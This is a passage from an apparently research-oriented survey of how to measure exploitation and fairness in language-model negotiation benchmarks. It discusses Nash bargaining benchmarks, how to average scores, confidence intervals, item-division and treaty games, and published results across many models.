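This step adds the two parties' payoffs together, so it assumes that a point is worth the same to both. If we double Bob's values, Alice's effect of size at (9, 3) changes from −0.68 to −1.57 and her effect of division from +1.68 to +2.57. Her total is still 1, but how it splits between the two effects depends on an arbitrary choice of units.

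The assumption is reasonable for payoffs in dollars, and it lets experimenters break down the effect of size further. When each of Liang and Xu's nine models negotiated with a copy of itself, the agents lost an average of 4.6% of the available surplus. Poor contract terms, mainly the wrong quantities, accounted for 2.9 percentage points of this loss, and failed deals accounted for 1.1. The remaining 0.6 came from contracts that lost money for one party.

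### Failed deals

Suppose Alice demands the bicycle and the clock in every game. Bob agrees half the time, and the other games end without a deal. If we count only the agreements, Alice averages 9, 1 above her fair share. If we count each failure as zero, she averages 4.5, 3.5 below her fair share. Bob's average falls from 3 to 1.5, so his shortfall rises from 2 to 3.5. Counting failures therefore makes Alice look less exploitative if the index measures her own gain, but more exploitative if it measures her partner's shortfall.

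Whether to include failed negotiations depends on what the index is meant to measure. An index that includes only completed deals measures how partners fare when they accept, while one that includes failures measures what a partner can expect at the start. Liang and Xu count failed deals as zero when they measure efficiency but exclude them when they measure shares, because there is no surplus to divide. Their agents agreed in 98.9% of negotiations, so this choice had little effect. If an agent often walks away, the index should be reported with the failure rate.

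If Carrasco Pollo and colleagues could not extract a valid answer from a model, they stopped the negotiation, recorded a technical failure and excluded it from the other metrics. This avoids treating a formatting error as a refusal to deal, but it also means that the remaining scores describe weaker models only when they followed the format.

### Losses and very small fair shares

A party's share of the surplus makes no sense as a measure when that party loses money on the deal. One of Liang and Xu's buyers offered $2,400 for 40 units, reasoning that this would leave a small profit, but it could expect to lose $239. The seller would make $1,200, or 125% of the joint surplus. Liang and Xu left 138 such contracts out of their analysis of what determines the buyer's share, which is understandable but removes some of the most lopsided deals. The simple difference between a party's payoff and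 its Nash share still works, and puts the seller about $720 above its Nash share and the buyer about $720 below.

Ratios also become unstable when the fair surplus is close to zero. Suppose Alice's outside option is worth 9.5. The Nash solution with lotteries is then (9.75, 0.75), so her fair surplus is 0.25. If she gets all three items, her surplus is 0.5, which is 100% above her fair surplus but only a quarter of a point more.

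Accountants have the same problem with financial ratios. According to *New financial ratios based on the compositional data methodology* (2022), ratios tend to have a long upper tail and produce outliers even when the original figures are not unusual. Deleting these outliers makes the sample less representative, but keeping them distorts even a simple average.

One solution is a bounded score. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tests whether copies of a model can coordinate better than a Nash equilibrium predicts. It sets the benchmark at 0, the best possible outcome at +1 and the worst at −1, and scales scores above and below the benchmark separately. If we use the Nash bargaining solution as the benchmark instead, Alice scores +0.5 at (9, 3), because she gained 1 of the 2 points available above her fair share of 8. Bob scores −0.4. Outliers can't go beyond +1 or −1, but a point gained changes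 Alice's score four times as much as a point lost, because she can gain at most 2 points from her fair share and lose up to 8.

### Delay

The benchmarks in the bicycle example assume that Alice and Bob agree at once. If delay makes a deal less valuable, an experimenter can multiply each payoff by a discount factor for every round after the first. With a factor of 0.9, agreeing on (9, 3) in the third round gives payoffs of 9 × 0.81 = 7.29 and 3 × 0.81 = 2.43. Alice goes from 1 above her fair share to 0.71 below it, and Bob's shortfall rises from 2 to 2.57. Alice still takes 75% of what remains, so it helps to separate the effect of the deal's size from the effect of its division. The smaller deal lowers her payoff by 2.24, and the uneven division raises it by 1.53.

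Discounting reduced the share of the maximum joint surplus that Liang and Xu's agents achieved from 95% to 66%. Qwen3-Max, which took more rounds than any other model, fell from 99% to 51%. But the discount factors came from the prompt, and a round between two language models takes seconds. Liang and Xu therefore treat the discounted figures as a stress test. An index should discount for delay only if the delay causes a real loss, for example because goods spoil or a factory stands idle.

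### Averaging over many games

Suppose Alice plays two games. In the first, her fair share is 10 and she gets 8. In the second, her fair share is 1 and she gets 2. The ratios of her payoff to her fair share are 0.8 and 2, which average 1.4, so she looks exploitative, at 40% above her fair share. But her payoffs total 10 and her fair shares total 11, so by totals she is 9% below and looks exploited.

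The statistician Udny Yule called the first method an average of ratios and the second a ratio of averages. The second equals the average of the ratios weighted by each game's fair share. *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* reports Kitagawa's advice to choose between them according to the question. For exploitation, the ratio of averages shows how much an agent takes overall. The average of ratios shows what happens in a typical game, but it can mislead if the ratios vary widely.

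An average percentage is a sensible measure if each game stands for a different customer and the customers matter equally, however much they are trading. The stricter rule in *Effective Communication of Scientific Results* (2024), that the arithmetic average of normalised quantities is always wrong, is therefore too strong for this purpose.

The difference also appears in Liang and Xu's experiment. When GPT-5-mini negotiated with itself, the buyer's share averaged 41.9% across deals. Buyers made an average profit of $655 and sellers $777, so buyers received 45.8% of the total profit. The second figure is higher because buyers got a larger share of the more valuable deals.

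The average of a set of ratios also depends on which quantity is the numerator. *Accounting statement analysis at industry level* (2023) gives an example in which one account is 1, 100 and 10,000 times as large as another at three firms. The average ratio is 3,367. Inverting each ratio gives an average of 0.3367, which implies that the first account is only about three times as large. With the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n ratios, the first account is 100 times as large either way. However, the geometric mean becomes zero if even one negotiation fails and leaves a party with nothing.

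Some indices might count only gains above the fair share and treat everything else as zero, which makes ordinary variation look like exploitation. If two identical agents each end up 1 point above their fair share in half their games and 1 point below in the other half, both should average zero, but they average +0.5 when negative scores are counted as zero.

### Confidence intervals

The usual 95% confidence interval is the average score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of games. If Alice averages 0.5 above her fair share over 1,000 games, with a standard deviation of 3, the interval runs from 0.31 to 0.69. This seems to be good evidence that she takes more than her fair share.

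The calculation assumes that the games are independent. They probably aren't if the experimenter created 20 sets of items and used each one 50 times, because a set that favours Alice will tend to favour her every time. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), which tests whether agents break European law, has a similar structure, with 600 requests adapted from 60 originals. It uses a clustered standard error, which in a negotiation experiment with n games would be

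√(ordinary standard error² + (1/n²) × the sum, over all ordered pairs of different games with the same items, of (first score − average) × (second score − average))

If games with the same items tend to fall on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If the correlation between two such games is 0.2, the standard error of Alice's average is 3.3 times as large, and the interval, which runs from −0.11 to 1.11, now includes zero.

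A correction of this size is not unusual. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for comparing language models, notes that clustered standard errors can be more than three times the ordinary ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors in typical LLM evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. For experiments with fewer than a few hundred data points, a 2025 position paper by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, cited in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026), advises against intervals that rely on the central limit theorem, as this one does.

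Experimenters can also reduce the noise by having two models play each set of items twice, swapping roles in between, so that an advantage built into one role largely cancels out. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this kind of paired comparison for language model evaluations in general. Liang and Xu had pairs of different models negotiate in both directions, with 240 negotiations each way, and clustered their standard errors by experimental condition.

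*When Pair Count Is Not the Sample Size* (2026) addresses another correction, needed when many models are tested against each other. Thirty models can form 435 pairs, but these are not independent observations. If one model concedes too easily, for example, that affects all 29 of its pairings. The paper cites a method by Aronow, Samii and Assenova (2015) that allows for correlation between any two pairs that share a model.

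Repeated rounds between the same two agents are not independent, so *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) first averages the results within each pair. It then recalculates the overall result 10,000 times, each time using 20 pairs drawn at random from the original 20, with repeats allowed, to see how much it varies.

Zhang and colleagues spread their games over many models, different levels of competition and groups of up to ten agents, so each comparison uses far fewer games than the total.

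## What do the scores look like when agents divide items?

Zhang and colleagues found the strongest signs of exploitation when agents divided items or negotiated diplomatic accords. For items, this is partly because each one goes to a single party, so an agent can lose most of its payoff by giving up one valuable item.

### The rules of the game

The usual version of the game comes from *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), which used it to train neural networks to negotiate in ordinary English. Two players see the same pool of five to seven items (books, hats and balls). Each player has private values for the items, and the whole pool is worth 10 points to each player. Every item is worth something to at least one player and some are worth something to both, so the players cannot both score 10.

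The players exchange messages until one of them marks the deal as done. Each then separately enters the terms, and both get zero if the entries conflict. They can also give up after ten turns, in which case both get zero.

LLM agents still play this game with small changes. In a version run by Softmax, an AI research company, two players take turns stating how many of each item they want, and either can accept the other's latest offer. They may add a short message, but only the offer is binding.

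Lewis and colleagues first collected 5,808 dialogues between people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The players agreed in 80% of the dialogues and scored 6.0 on average. About 77% of their deals were on the Pareto frontier.

### Larger deals, worse-off partners

Lewis and colleagues trained a network to imitate the messages in these dialogues. They then improved it by training it against a fixed copy of the imitator, with rewards for the points it won, and by having it simulate how a conversation might continue before choosing what to write. The table shows the average scores, with failed negotiations counted as zero.

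| Agent | Partner | Agreement rate | Agent's score | Partner's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | Imitator | 88% | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| Improved agent | Imitator | 94% | 8.3 | 4.2 |
| Imitator | People | 77% | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| Improved agent | People | 57% | 4.6 | 4.2 |

When the improved agent negotiated with the imitator, the joint payoff rose from 10.9 to 12.5, but the imitator scored 1.3 points less. About 0.9 of the agent's 2.9-point gain came from larger deals and 2.0 from taking a larger share, according to Kitagawa's method for separating the size of a deal from its division. The imitator was an easy opponent because it was too willing to compromise and the improved agent had practised against it. The result therefore reflects how exploitable the imitator was more than how the agent would treat other partners.

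Against people, who were harder to beat, the improved agent scored no more than the imitator had, but its partners averaged 1.6 points less than the imitator's. An index based on partner shortfall would show considerable harm here that an index based on the agent's own gain would not. Much of that harm came from negotiations that ended without a deal. In completed deals, the improved agent averaged 8.0 points and the people 7.1.

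Lewis and colleagues also found cases in which an agent feigned interest in an item that was worthless to it, then conceded the item as if compromising. This tactic is possible because agents can't see how much each item is worth to their partner.

### How one item can dominate the score

A mistake about one item can change the scores a lot, as when Alice and Bob divide the bicycle, lamp and clock. Alice values them at 8, 1 and 1, and Bob values them at 5, 3 and 2. The Nash solution gives Alice the bicycle and Bob the rest, for payoffs of (8, 5). Suppose Alice wrongly believes that Bob will walk away unless he gets the bicycle, and lets him have it along with the lamp. The payoffs become (1, 8), which puts Bob 60% above his fair share and Alice 88% below hers, mostly because she was wrong about the bicycle.

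The effect also depends on how similar the two parties' values are. In the next table, Alice's values stay the same while Bob's move closer to hers. The distance is the sum of the differences between their values for each item. The Nash payoffs are calculated with lotteries allowed. Each score is the percentage by which a party's payoff is above or below its fair share.

| Bob's values for bicycle, lamp, clock | Distance from Alice's values | Largest joint payoff | Nash payoffs (Alice, Bob) | Scores if Alice gets only the bicycle | Scores if she also gets the clock |
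|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 5, 4 | 14 | 17 | (8, 9) | 0%, 0% | +12.5%, −44% |
| 5, 3, 2 | 6 | 13 | (8, 5) | 0%, 0% | +12.5%, −40% |
| 8, 1, 1 | 0 | 10 | (5, 5) | +60%, −60% | +80%, −80% |

When two agents value the items identically, no allocation gives both of them the fair share of 5. Whoever gets the bicycle ends up at least 60% above the fair share, even after negotiating politely. If two identical agents each get the bicycle in half their games, an index that counts only gains gives both an average of +30%.

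Ruling out lotteries makes this worse, because the allocations (8, 2) and (2, 8) then tie for the highest product and a program might treat either as the fair one. If Alice gets the bicycle, her score is zero measured against (8, 2) and +300% measured against (2, 8). An experimenter has to handle such ties explicitly, for example by averaging the tied payoffs.

### What happens when the agents want the same things

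A common way to make this game more competitive is to give the two sides more similar values. *Game-theoretic LLM* (2024) measures difficulty as the negative of the distance between the two sides' values. It tested four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on the 50 hardest games in its dataset. Of these games, 44 had an envy-free allocation, so a fair division is usually possible even when the values are similar.

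Zhang and colleagues found that more competition lowered the agents' total payoff in all three of their games. In item division, if competition means that the agents value the items similarly, we would expect some drop even from perfect negotiators. In the table, the largest possible total payoff falls from 17 to 10 as Bob's values approach Alice's. To tell whether the agents also negotiate worse, we need to compare their total payoff with the largest possible one in each game.

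More capable models generally earned higher payoffs, but Zhang and colleagues found that payoffs no longer rose consistently with capability when competition was high. This may be because a skilled negotiator has fewer good trades to find when both sides want the same things. It can still gain by holding out for the most valuable item, but if both agents hold out, they may fail to agree. Differences in capability also had less stable effects in item division than in treaty bargaining.

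### Aggressive and agreeable agents

An earlier experiment suggests that having more to trade can reduce exploitation. In *LLMs with Personalities in Multi-issue Negotiation Games*, Noh and Chang (2024) gave GPT-4-turbo ten personalities, each high or low in one of the "Big Five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The agents played 1,000 games in which they divided $100, and 500 in which they divided 10 apples, 10 bananas and 10 crepes. One player valued each apple at $1, each banana at $2 and each crepe at $3, while the other valued them at $3, $2 and $1. Both players knew both sets of values, and both got nothing if they hadn't agreed after six rounds.

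When the agents with low and high agreeableness divided the $100, the less agreeable agent got more than half on average. In completed deals, it averaged $67 when it made the first offer and $59 when its partner did. These averages are 34% and 18% above the fair share, taken here as the Nash share of $50.

The outcomes were much closer to equal when the same two personalities divided food. The Nash solution gives all the crepes to the player who values them most, all the apples to the other, and half the bananas to each, so each player gets $40. Noh and Chang attribute the smaller gap to each player's favourite food being the other's least favourite. Each could therefore trade food it valued little for food it valued highly.

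This seems to conflict with the strong exploitation signals Zhang and colleagues found in item allocation, but the two studies made different comparisons. Noh and Chang compared food with a single sum of money, whereas Zhang and colleagues compared items with accords and shared projects. The food also came in small units. Misjudging one crepe costs a player at most $3, or 7.5% of the fair share, while Alice's bicycle is her entire fair share. Noh and Chang expected the results to move closer to those for the $100 if the players had similar preferences.

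The food game allowed severe exploitation because the second player could always make the last offer. A first player who cares only about money should accept any final offer worth more than zero, so in equilibrium the second player keeps everything except one crepe, which gives it $59 and leaves the first player $3. The agents did not behave this way, and 64 of the 130 food games that reached the final round ended with a refusal that left both players with nothing.

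Refusals also limited what aggressive agents could earn. The agents agreed in 89% of the food games but only 64% of the money games. The agent with low agreeableness had among the highest payoffs when it made a deal, but it never reached one with a copy of itself in the money games. When Noh and Chang included failed negotiations, agents with more accommodating personalities earned the most.

The experiment mainly shows that GPT-4-turbo could follow the personality descriptions in its prompts and that these descriptions affected who gained. It does not show that the model tends to exploit others. The prompt for low agreeableness described the agent as "aggressive" and "competitive" and said that it "stretches truth", while the prompt for high agreeableness said that the agent "yields under conflict". All the agents also saw an example turn in which a player deliberately made a low offer.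 Noh and Chang found the agents generally more fair than rational, and suggested that this might be a built-in limit on exploitation.

More recent work has also found that instructions matter a great deal. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) ran a competition in which participants wrote and refined prompts for agents that then took part in more than 120,000 negotiations. Liang and Xu told their agents how patient to be, separately from what delay actually cost the company they represented. This instruction accounted for 90% of the explained variation in how the agents divided the surplus. A company can thus get more by choosing a patient agent, without using a better model, although the best setting varied by role and model.

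Newer models are also better negotiators than GPT-4-turbo was. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) found in *PieArena* that GPT-5 matched or outperformed trained business students in scenarios from an MBA negotiation course. The frequent refusals in Noh and Chang's games may therefore not be typical of newer models.

Greater ability can benefit both sides. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) tested two sizes of OpenAI's open-weight model, GPT-oss, on a one-shot division game in which players do best when they claim different items. The larger model earned more for itself and raised the players' joint payoff, even when its prompt told it to be greedy. However, *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) argues from its negotiation experiments that improving general ability does not guarantee fair outcomes.

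### Which agent would a self-interested user choose?

An agent's average payoff depends on which opponents it faces. The 2025 University of Michigan workshop paper *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, by Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, examines which agents self-interested users would choose if they took one another's choices into account. In the bargaining game, two parties divide several items, delay reduces the value of a deal, and each party has an explicit outside option. The paper compares nine LLM variants with agents trained by reinforcement learning and with simple fixed strategies, including a rigid one called Tough.

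Their method treats the choice of agent as a move in a larger game, called a meta-game. The experimenters have the agents negotiate with one another many times and record the average payoff for every pairing, including each agent with a copy of itself. They then look for an equilibrium, which is a mix of agents from which no user could gain by switching. Here is an invented example with three agents:

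| User's agent | Payoff against Firm | Payoff against Balanced | Payoff against Soft | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | 3 | 5 | 9 | 5.7 |
| Balanced | 4 | 6 | 6 | 5.3 |
| Soft | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3.7 |

Firm has the highest average, but only because it does so well against Soft. Users who knew these numbers would not choose Soft, since Balanced earns more than it does against every opponent. Without Soft, Balanced earns more than Firm against both remaining opponents. In the only equilibrium, everyone uses Balanced and gets 6.

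This affects how we interpret an exploitation score. If the fair share is 6, Firm takes 50% more than that from Soft, but this pairing does not occur in equilibrium. It could still be common in practice, because users might keep a weak agent that is cheap or not realise that it is losing them money. Participants in Anthropic's Project Deal apparently didn't realise this. The equilibrium describes only what well-informed users would choose, while the full table also shows what could happen to other users.

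Smithline and colleagues measured individual success by regret, which is how much more a user could have earned by choosing the best available agent against the equilibrium mix. In the example, a user who chose Firm would get 5 instead of 6, so Firm's regret is 1. They measured social benefit by envy-freeness and by welfare, the sum of the parties' payoffs.

Welfare matters as well as envy, because an envy-free deal can still be wasteful. If Noh and Chang's agents had split every kind of food equally, neither would have envied the other, but each would have received $30, 25% below the Nash share.

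OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o offered the best combination of welfare and fairness and were the least exploitable. Tough, a much simpler agent, exposed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones. Tough's success is more instructive because it shows that testing language models only against one another can miss weaknesses that a stubborn opponent would find. Similarly, an equilibrium among the tested agents might not hold if a new agent joined.

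Equilibria can also be sensitive to small errors in the payoffs. If Firm's true payoff against Balanced were 6.5 instead of 5, some users would gain by switching to Firm, and in equilibrium a third of all users would use it. Smithline and colleagues therefore estimated the uncertainty in their results by bootstrapping, which repeats the analysis on random resamples of the data.

They also varied how much strategic advice the prompts contained and found that more advice reduced blatant mistakes. When an agent has an outside option, one such mistake would be accepting a deal worth less than walking away. This can raise the other agent's exploitation score even if that agent made an ordinary offer, so a few lines of advice to the weaker negotiator could lower the stronger one's score without changing how the stronger one negotiates.

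## What do the scores look like when agents negotiate a diplomatic accord?

All parties to a diplomatic accord agree to the same terms. If Alice gets the bicycle, Bob gets no use from it, but two countries that sign a treaty to build a bridge both get the bridge. They also have to settle its site, tolls and opening date together, and each country cares about some of these terms more than others.

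In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), two agents negotiate a job contract as a hiring manager and a candidate, each with a private payoff table. On some issues, both sides want the same option. On others, they want different options but care to different degrees, so each can concede the issues that matter less to it. This trade is called logrolling, and it isn't possible when price is the only issue.

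### A treaty with two terms

Suppose two countries, North and South, negotiate over a bridge. The site, x, runs from 0 (where South wants it) to 1 (where North wants it). The toll, y, runs from 0 (the low toll South wants) to 1 (the high toll North wants). Without a treaty there is no bridge and both get 0. Otherwise their payoffs are

North's payoff = 0.8x + 0.2y

South's payoff = 0.4(1 − x) + 0.6(1 − y)

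North cares mostly about the site and South mostly about the toll. The table compares five possible treaties. Each score is how far a country's payoff is above or below its Nash share.

| Treaty | North's payoff | South's payoff | Total | North's score | South's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1, y = 0 (Nash) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0% | 0% |
| x = 0.5, y = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | −37.5% | −17% |
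| x = 1, y = 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 1.36 | +2.5% | −10% |
| x = 1, y = 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.2 | +12.5% | −50% |
| x = 0.5, y = 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | −50% | +33% |

In the Nash solution, North gets its preferred site and South gets its low toll. Both countries do worse if they meet halfway on both terms, although that deal looks fairer because the payoffs are equal. Neither country gets more than its fair share, so neither scores as exploiting the other.

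*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) proposes a test for this mistake. Two agents divide two issues of 100 units each. Each agent values one issue at 2 per unit and the other at 1, and they favour different issues. Splitting both issues evenly gives a joint payoff of 300, while giving each agent the issue it values more gives 400. The paper predicts that LLM agents will drift towards the even split, but reports no results. Even agents that understand their partner might do this, since *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* found that agents told about a partner's preferences modelled them accurately but did not reliably get better outcomes.

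If the toll rises from 0 to 0.5 while the bridge stays at North's site, North gains 0.1 and South loses 0.3. North's score of +12.5% is small compared with the harm to South. The scores also depend on which country exploits the other. In each of the last two treaties, one country pushes the other 50% below its fair share, but South scores +33% for doing so and North scores only +12.5%. North's fair share is close to the most it can get, so its score cannot exceed +25%, while South's can reach +67%. A model that always played South could therefore seem more exploitative than one that always played North, which is another reason to have models swap roles.

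The treaty with a toll of 0.1 is better for both countries than meeting halfway, but North still takes slightly more than its fair share. A skilled agent could therefore exploit its partner while leaving it better off than a halfway compromise would have.

### When both sides care about the same term

When two parties want opposite things on every term, an accord is mathematically the same as dividing goods that can be cut into pieces of any size. So the main difference from the bicycle example is that the parties can compromise within a term, which matters most when they have the same priorities. The next table keeps North's weights at 0.8 and 0.2 and changes South's.

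| South's weights for site and toll | Largest total payoff | Nash payoffs (North, South) | Scores if they meet halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.6 | 1.4 | (0.8, 0.6) | −37.5%, −17% |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 1.2 | (0.67, 0.5) | −25%, 0% |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 1.0 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0%, 0% |

As South's priorities approach North's, the largest total payoff falls, as it did in item division. But meeting halfway, which was wasteful at first, becomes perfectly fair. Alice and Bob had no fair way to allocate the bicycle once they valued everything identically.

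An agent that splits every difference would therefore seem to improve as competition increases, even though its behavior doesn't change. Also, when the terms of an accord can be finely adjusted, no agent has to take too much, so a high exploitation score is better evidence of how the agents negotiated than the same score would be in item division. This is less true if each term has only a few options.

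### What Zhang and colleagues found

In Zhang and colleagues' accord game, the agents negotiate over several turns and the benchmark is the Nash bargaining solution, as in item division. The thesis and workshop abstracts do not state how many terms an accord has or whether the terms are continuous. Payoffs again generally rose with capability, while competition lowered the total payoff.

The two abstracts seem to conflict on exploitation. According to the thesis abstract, dated April 2026, signals of exploitation were strongest in item division and diplomatic accords. In the later workshop abstract, Zhang and colleagues report that treaty bargaining "absorbs capability gaps more stably than the other two" games. If accords absorb these gaps well, it is unclear why they would show some of the strongest exploitation.

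Neither abstract explains this, but both statements can be true if the first describes the average level of exploitation and the second describes how much exploitation depends on the capability gap. In the invented example below, the score is the average amount by which the party that comes out ahead exceeds its fair share.

| Game | Score with equally capable models | Score with a large capability gap | Average | Increase |
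|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item division | 5% | 25% | 15% | 20 points |
| Diplomatic accord | 14% | 18% | 16% | 4 points |
| Shared projects | 0% | 12% | 6% | 12 points |

Here items and accords have the highest average scores, as in the thesis, and accord scores change least with the capability gap, as in the workshop paper. This is an inference about how the findings might fit together. "Stably" could also mean that the effect of a capability gap varied less between models, or that the joint surplus fell less. The two abstracts might draw on different sets of games, since the thesis calls its experiments with more than two agents preliminary and the workshop paper covers groups of up to ten.

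If the inference is right, much of the exploitation in accords would occur even between equally capable agents. Comparing self-play with cross-play would be one way to check this. If one side still ended up well above its fair share when a model negotiated with a copy of itself, the cause would have to be something other than a capability gap, such as an advantage from speaking first.

Finely adjustable terms could explain why a capability gap matters less in an accord. If a weaker agent playing South gives away a tenth of the toll range, it loses 10% of its fair share, whereas Alice lost 88% of hers by wrongly giving up the bicycle and the lamp. This explanation is also speculative, and it would fail if the terms in Zhang's game came in large steps.

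### Agreements that leave one party out

*Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) adapts a role-play exercise used to teach negotiation for six LLM agents. One agent represents a company that wants to build something, such as an airport. The others represent a funder and groups that would benefit from the project, want to restrict it, or oppose it. They negotiate over five issues, each with three to five options, which makes 720 possible deals. Each party has private scores for the options and a minimum total score it should insist on.

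The company opens by proposing its ideal deal. The agents then support earlier proposals or make new ones for 24 rounds, after which the company makes a final proposal. That proposal passes if it meets the minimums of at least five parties, including the company and the funder. In the basic game, 55 of the 720 possible deals would pass, and only 12 meet everyone's minimum.

When GPT-4 played all six roles, the final deal passed in 81% of games but met all six parties' minimums in only 33%. In 48% of games, the deal passed but left one party worse off than no deal, because a party's minimum is also its disagreement payoff. The Nash solution would never choose such a deal. Majority voting can produce this loss, which a two-party negotiation would normally prevent because either side can refuse.

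When Carrasco Pollo and colleagues re-ran this game with more models, the difference was even larger for some of them. The table shows some of their results, from 20 games per model, alongside the original result for GPT-4.

| Player | Final deal passed | Final deal met all six minimums |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (original study) | 81% | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 10% |
| Mistral-Small | 80% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85% | 0% |
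| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 90% | 65% |
| Simple algorithm | 63% | 47% |

Qwen2.5-72B passed deals more often than GPT-4, but each of its 17 successful deals left one party worse off than walking away. In the simple algorithm, each party in turn adjusts the current proposal, one issue at a time in random order, until the proposal meets that party's minimum. The algorithm passed fewer deals than GPT-4 but satisfied everyone more often. The DeepSeek model, trained to imitate a reasoning model, did better than the algorithm on both measures.

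Carrasco Pollo and colleagues also tracked three measures of the group's welfare: the sum of the parties' scores, the lowest score and the product of the scores. The three measures followed similar patterns during the negotiations, which the researchers took as a sign that no single agent was dominating. This is weak evidence of fairness because the product uses raw scores instead of surpluses (each party's score minus its minimum). Suppose two parties each have a minimum of 50. A deal worth 45 to the first and 90 to the second has a higher product (4,050) than a deal worth 60 to each (3,600), but the first party's surplus is −5, so it would be better off with no deal.

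An exact exploitation index would be easy to add to this game because the experimenters know every party's scores. They could find which of the 12 deals that satisfy everyone has the largest product of surpluses, then compare each party's actual payoff with its payoff under that deal.

### Comparing models in the same game

These games don't clearly show which model negotiates best. In the basic game, a deal passed 80% of the time with Mistral-Small and 85% with Qwen2.5-72B. In another game with a similar number of acceptable deals, the figures were 0% and 80%. In a third, they were 40% and 30%. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues conclude that the benchmark does not support an objective comparison. Some of the variation is probably noise, because a 40% success rate over 20 games has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points. But noise can't plausibly explain the difference between 0% and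 80%.

The prompt also had a large effect on some models. It can include instructions to calculate the value of earlier deals, infer the others' preferences, list candidate proposals and plan ahead. Across the 16 combinations of these steps, GPT-4o mini's success rate ranged from 5% to 65%, while Qwen2.5-72B's stayed between 80% and 95%. A large gap between two models might therefore shrink or grow with a different prompt.

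Abdelnabi and colleagues also mixed strong and weak models in the same negotiation. The success rate fell from 81% to 50% when GPT-3.5 played the company, and to 62% when it played the parties that stood to benefit from the project. Everyone was worse off, and the GPT-3.5 agents could also score lower than GPT-4 agents had in the same roles. A strong model therefore doesn't always gain from having a weak partner, because both fall short of their fair shares if the weak partner prevents a deal.

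Telling an agent to be greedy had a clearer effect on who gained. Abdelnabi and colleagues found that the final deal could over-reward a greedy agent at the expense of the others, including the company that proposed the deal. But greed made agreement less likely. With GPT-4, the success rate fell to 57% when one of the parties seeking restrictions was greedy and to 27% when the company was greedy.

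In the reproduction, a greedy environmental group again scored higher, but the number of deals that passed rose from 11 to 16 out of 20 with GPT-4o mini and from 17 to 19 with Qwen2.5-72B. These increases could be due to chance. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues suggest that the other parties may have made concessions earlier. If so, a high agreement rate could partly reflect how readily the others give in.

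### Voting for a bad deal

In Abdelnabi and colleagues' game, the parties do not formally vote on the final proposal, so a party can lose out no matter how well it understands its interests. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) changed the rules in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* so that agents vote on every proposal. Five parties negotiate over five issues with four options each, and a deal needs four votes, counting the proposer's. One party secretly wants the talks to fail.

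The table shows how often the agents reached a deal before the experimenters gave them any way to track whom to trust. An agreement is invalid if a party accepted it even though that party would have done better by walking away.

| Model | Agreements | Invalid agreements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini, without reasoning | 99.5% | 67.8% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini, with reasoning | 95.5% | 14.7% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast, without reasoning | 66.5% | 45.9% |
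| Grok-4.1-Fast, with reasoning | 41.5% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with reasoning | 94.5% | 0.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, with reasoning | 47.0% | 0% |

Without reasoning, GPT-5.4-Mini reached a deal almost every time, but often because agents voted against their own interests. Letting the model reason before acting removed most of these mistakes and lowered the agreement rate by only 4 percentage points. With Grok, reasoning eliminated the invalid agreements but made deals much less common.

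Such mistakes can raise the other parties' exploitation scores, so an experimenter could report the index together with how often agents accept these deals, or calculate the index with and without these deals.

### What happens after the parties sign

The benchmarks so far assume that a deal produces the results its terms describe. *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) tests what happens when the results may differ. In each game, six simulated countries negotiate in pairs once a year for five years over tariffs and access to each other's markets. A program checks that the signed terms are feasible, puts them into effect and calculates how much trade follows.

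A seller can promise more than it can produce, so promised goods may not arrive. Suppose an exporter can make 100 tonnes, and two buyers request 80 and 60 tonnes under their agreements with it. If both have equal priority, they get about 57 and 43 tonnes. An index calculated from the signed terms might show that the first buyer got its fair share, while one calculated from deliveries would show a shortfall. That shortfall would not necessarily mean that the exporter exploited the buyer, since the exporter could have misjudged demand.

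Agreements can also harm countries that had no part in them. If an importer promises one supplier a larger share of its market, the other suppliers' shares shrink in proportion. For example, suppose three suppliers have 20%, 50% and 30% of a market. If the first negotiates an increase to 30%, the others fall to 43.75% and 26.25%. Both signatories might get exactly their fair share of the deal, so a two-party index would show no exploitation, even though the other suppliers lose 10 percentage points of market share between them.

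Kong and colleagues score each country with an Economic Health Index, which combines growth, unemployment, inflation, trade balance and progress towards import and export targets. All the language-model agents use GPT-4o-mini but differ in their memory and planning tools.

| Agent | Agreement rate | Economic Health Index |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 15% | 38.4 |
| Fixed rules | 35% | 46.9 |
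| Model with a reasoning prompt | 75% | 57.1 |
| The same, with memory of the current game | 80% | 60.2 |
| TACTIC, which also learns from earlier outcomes | 85% | 68.8 |

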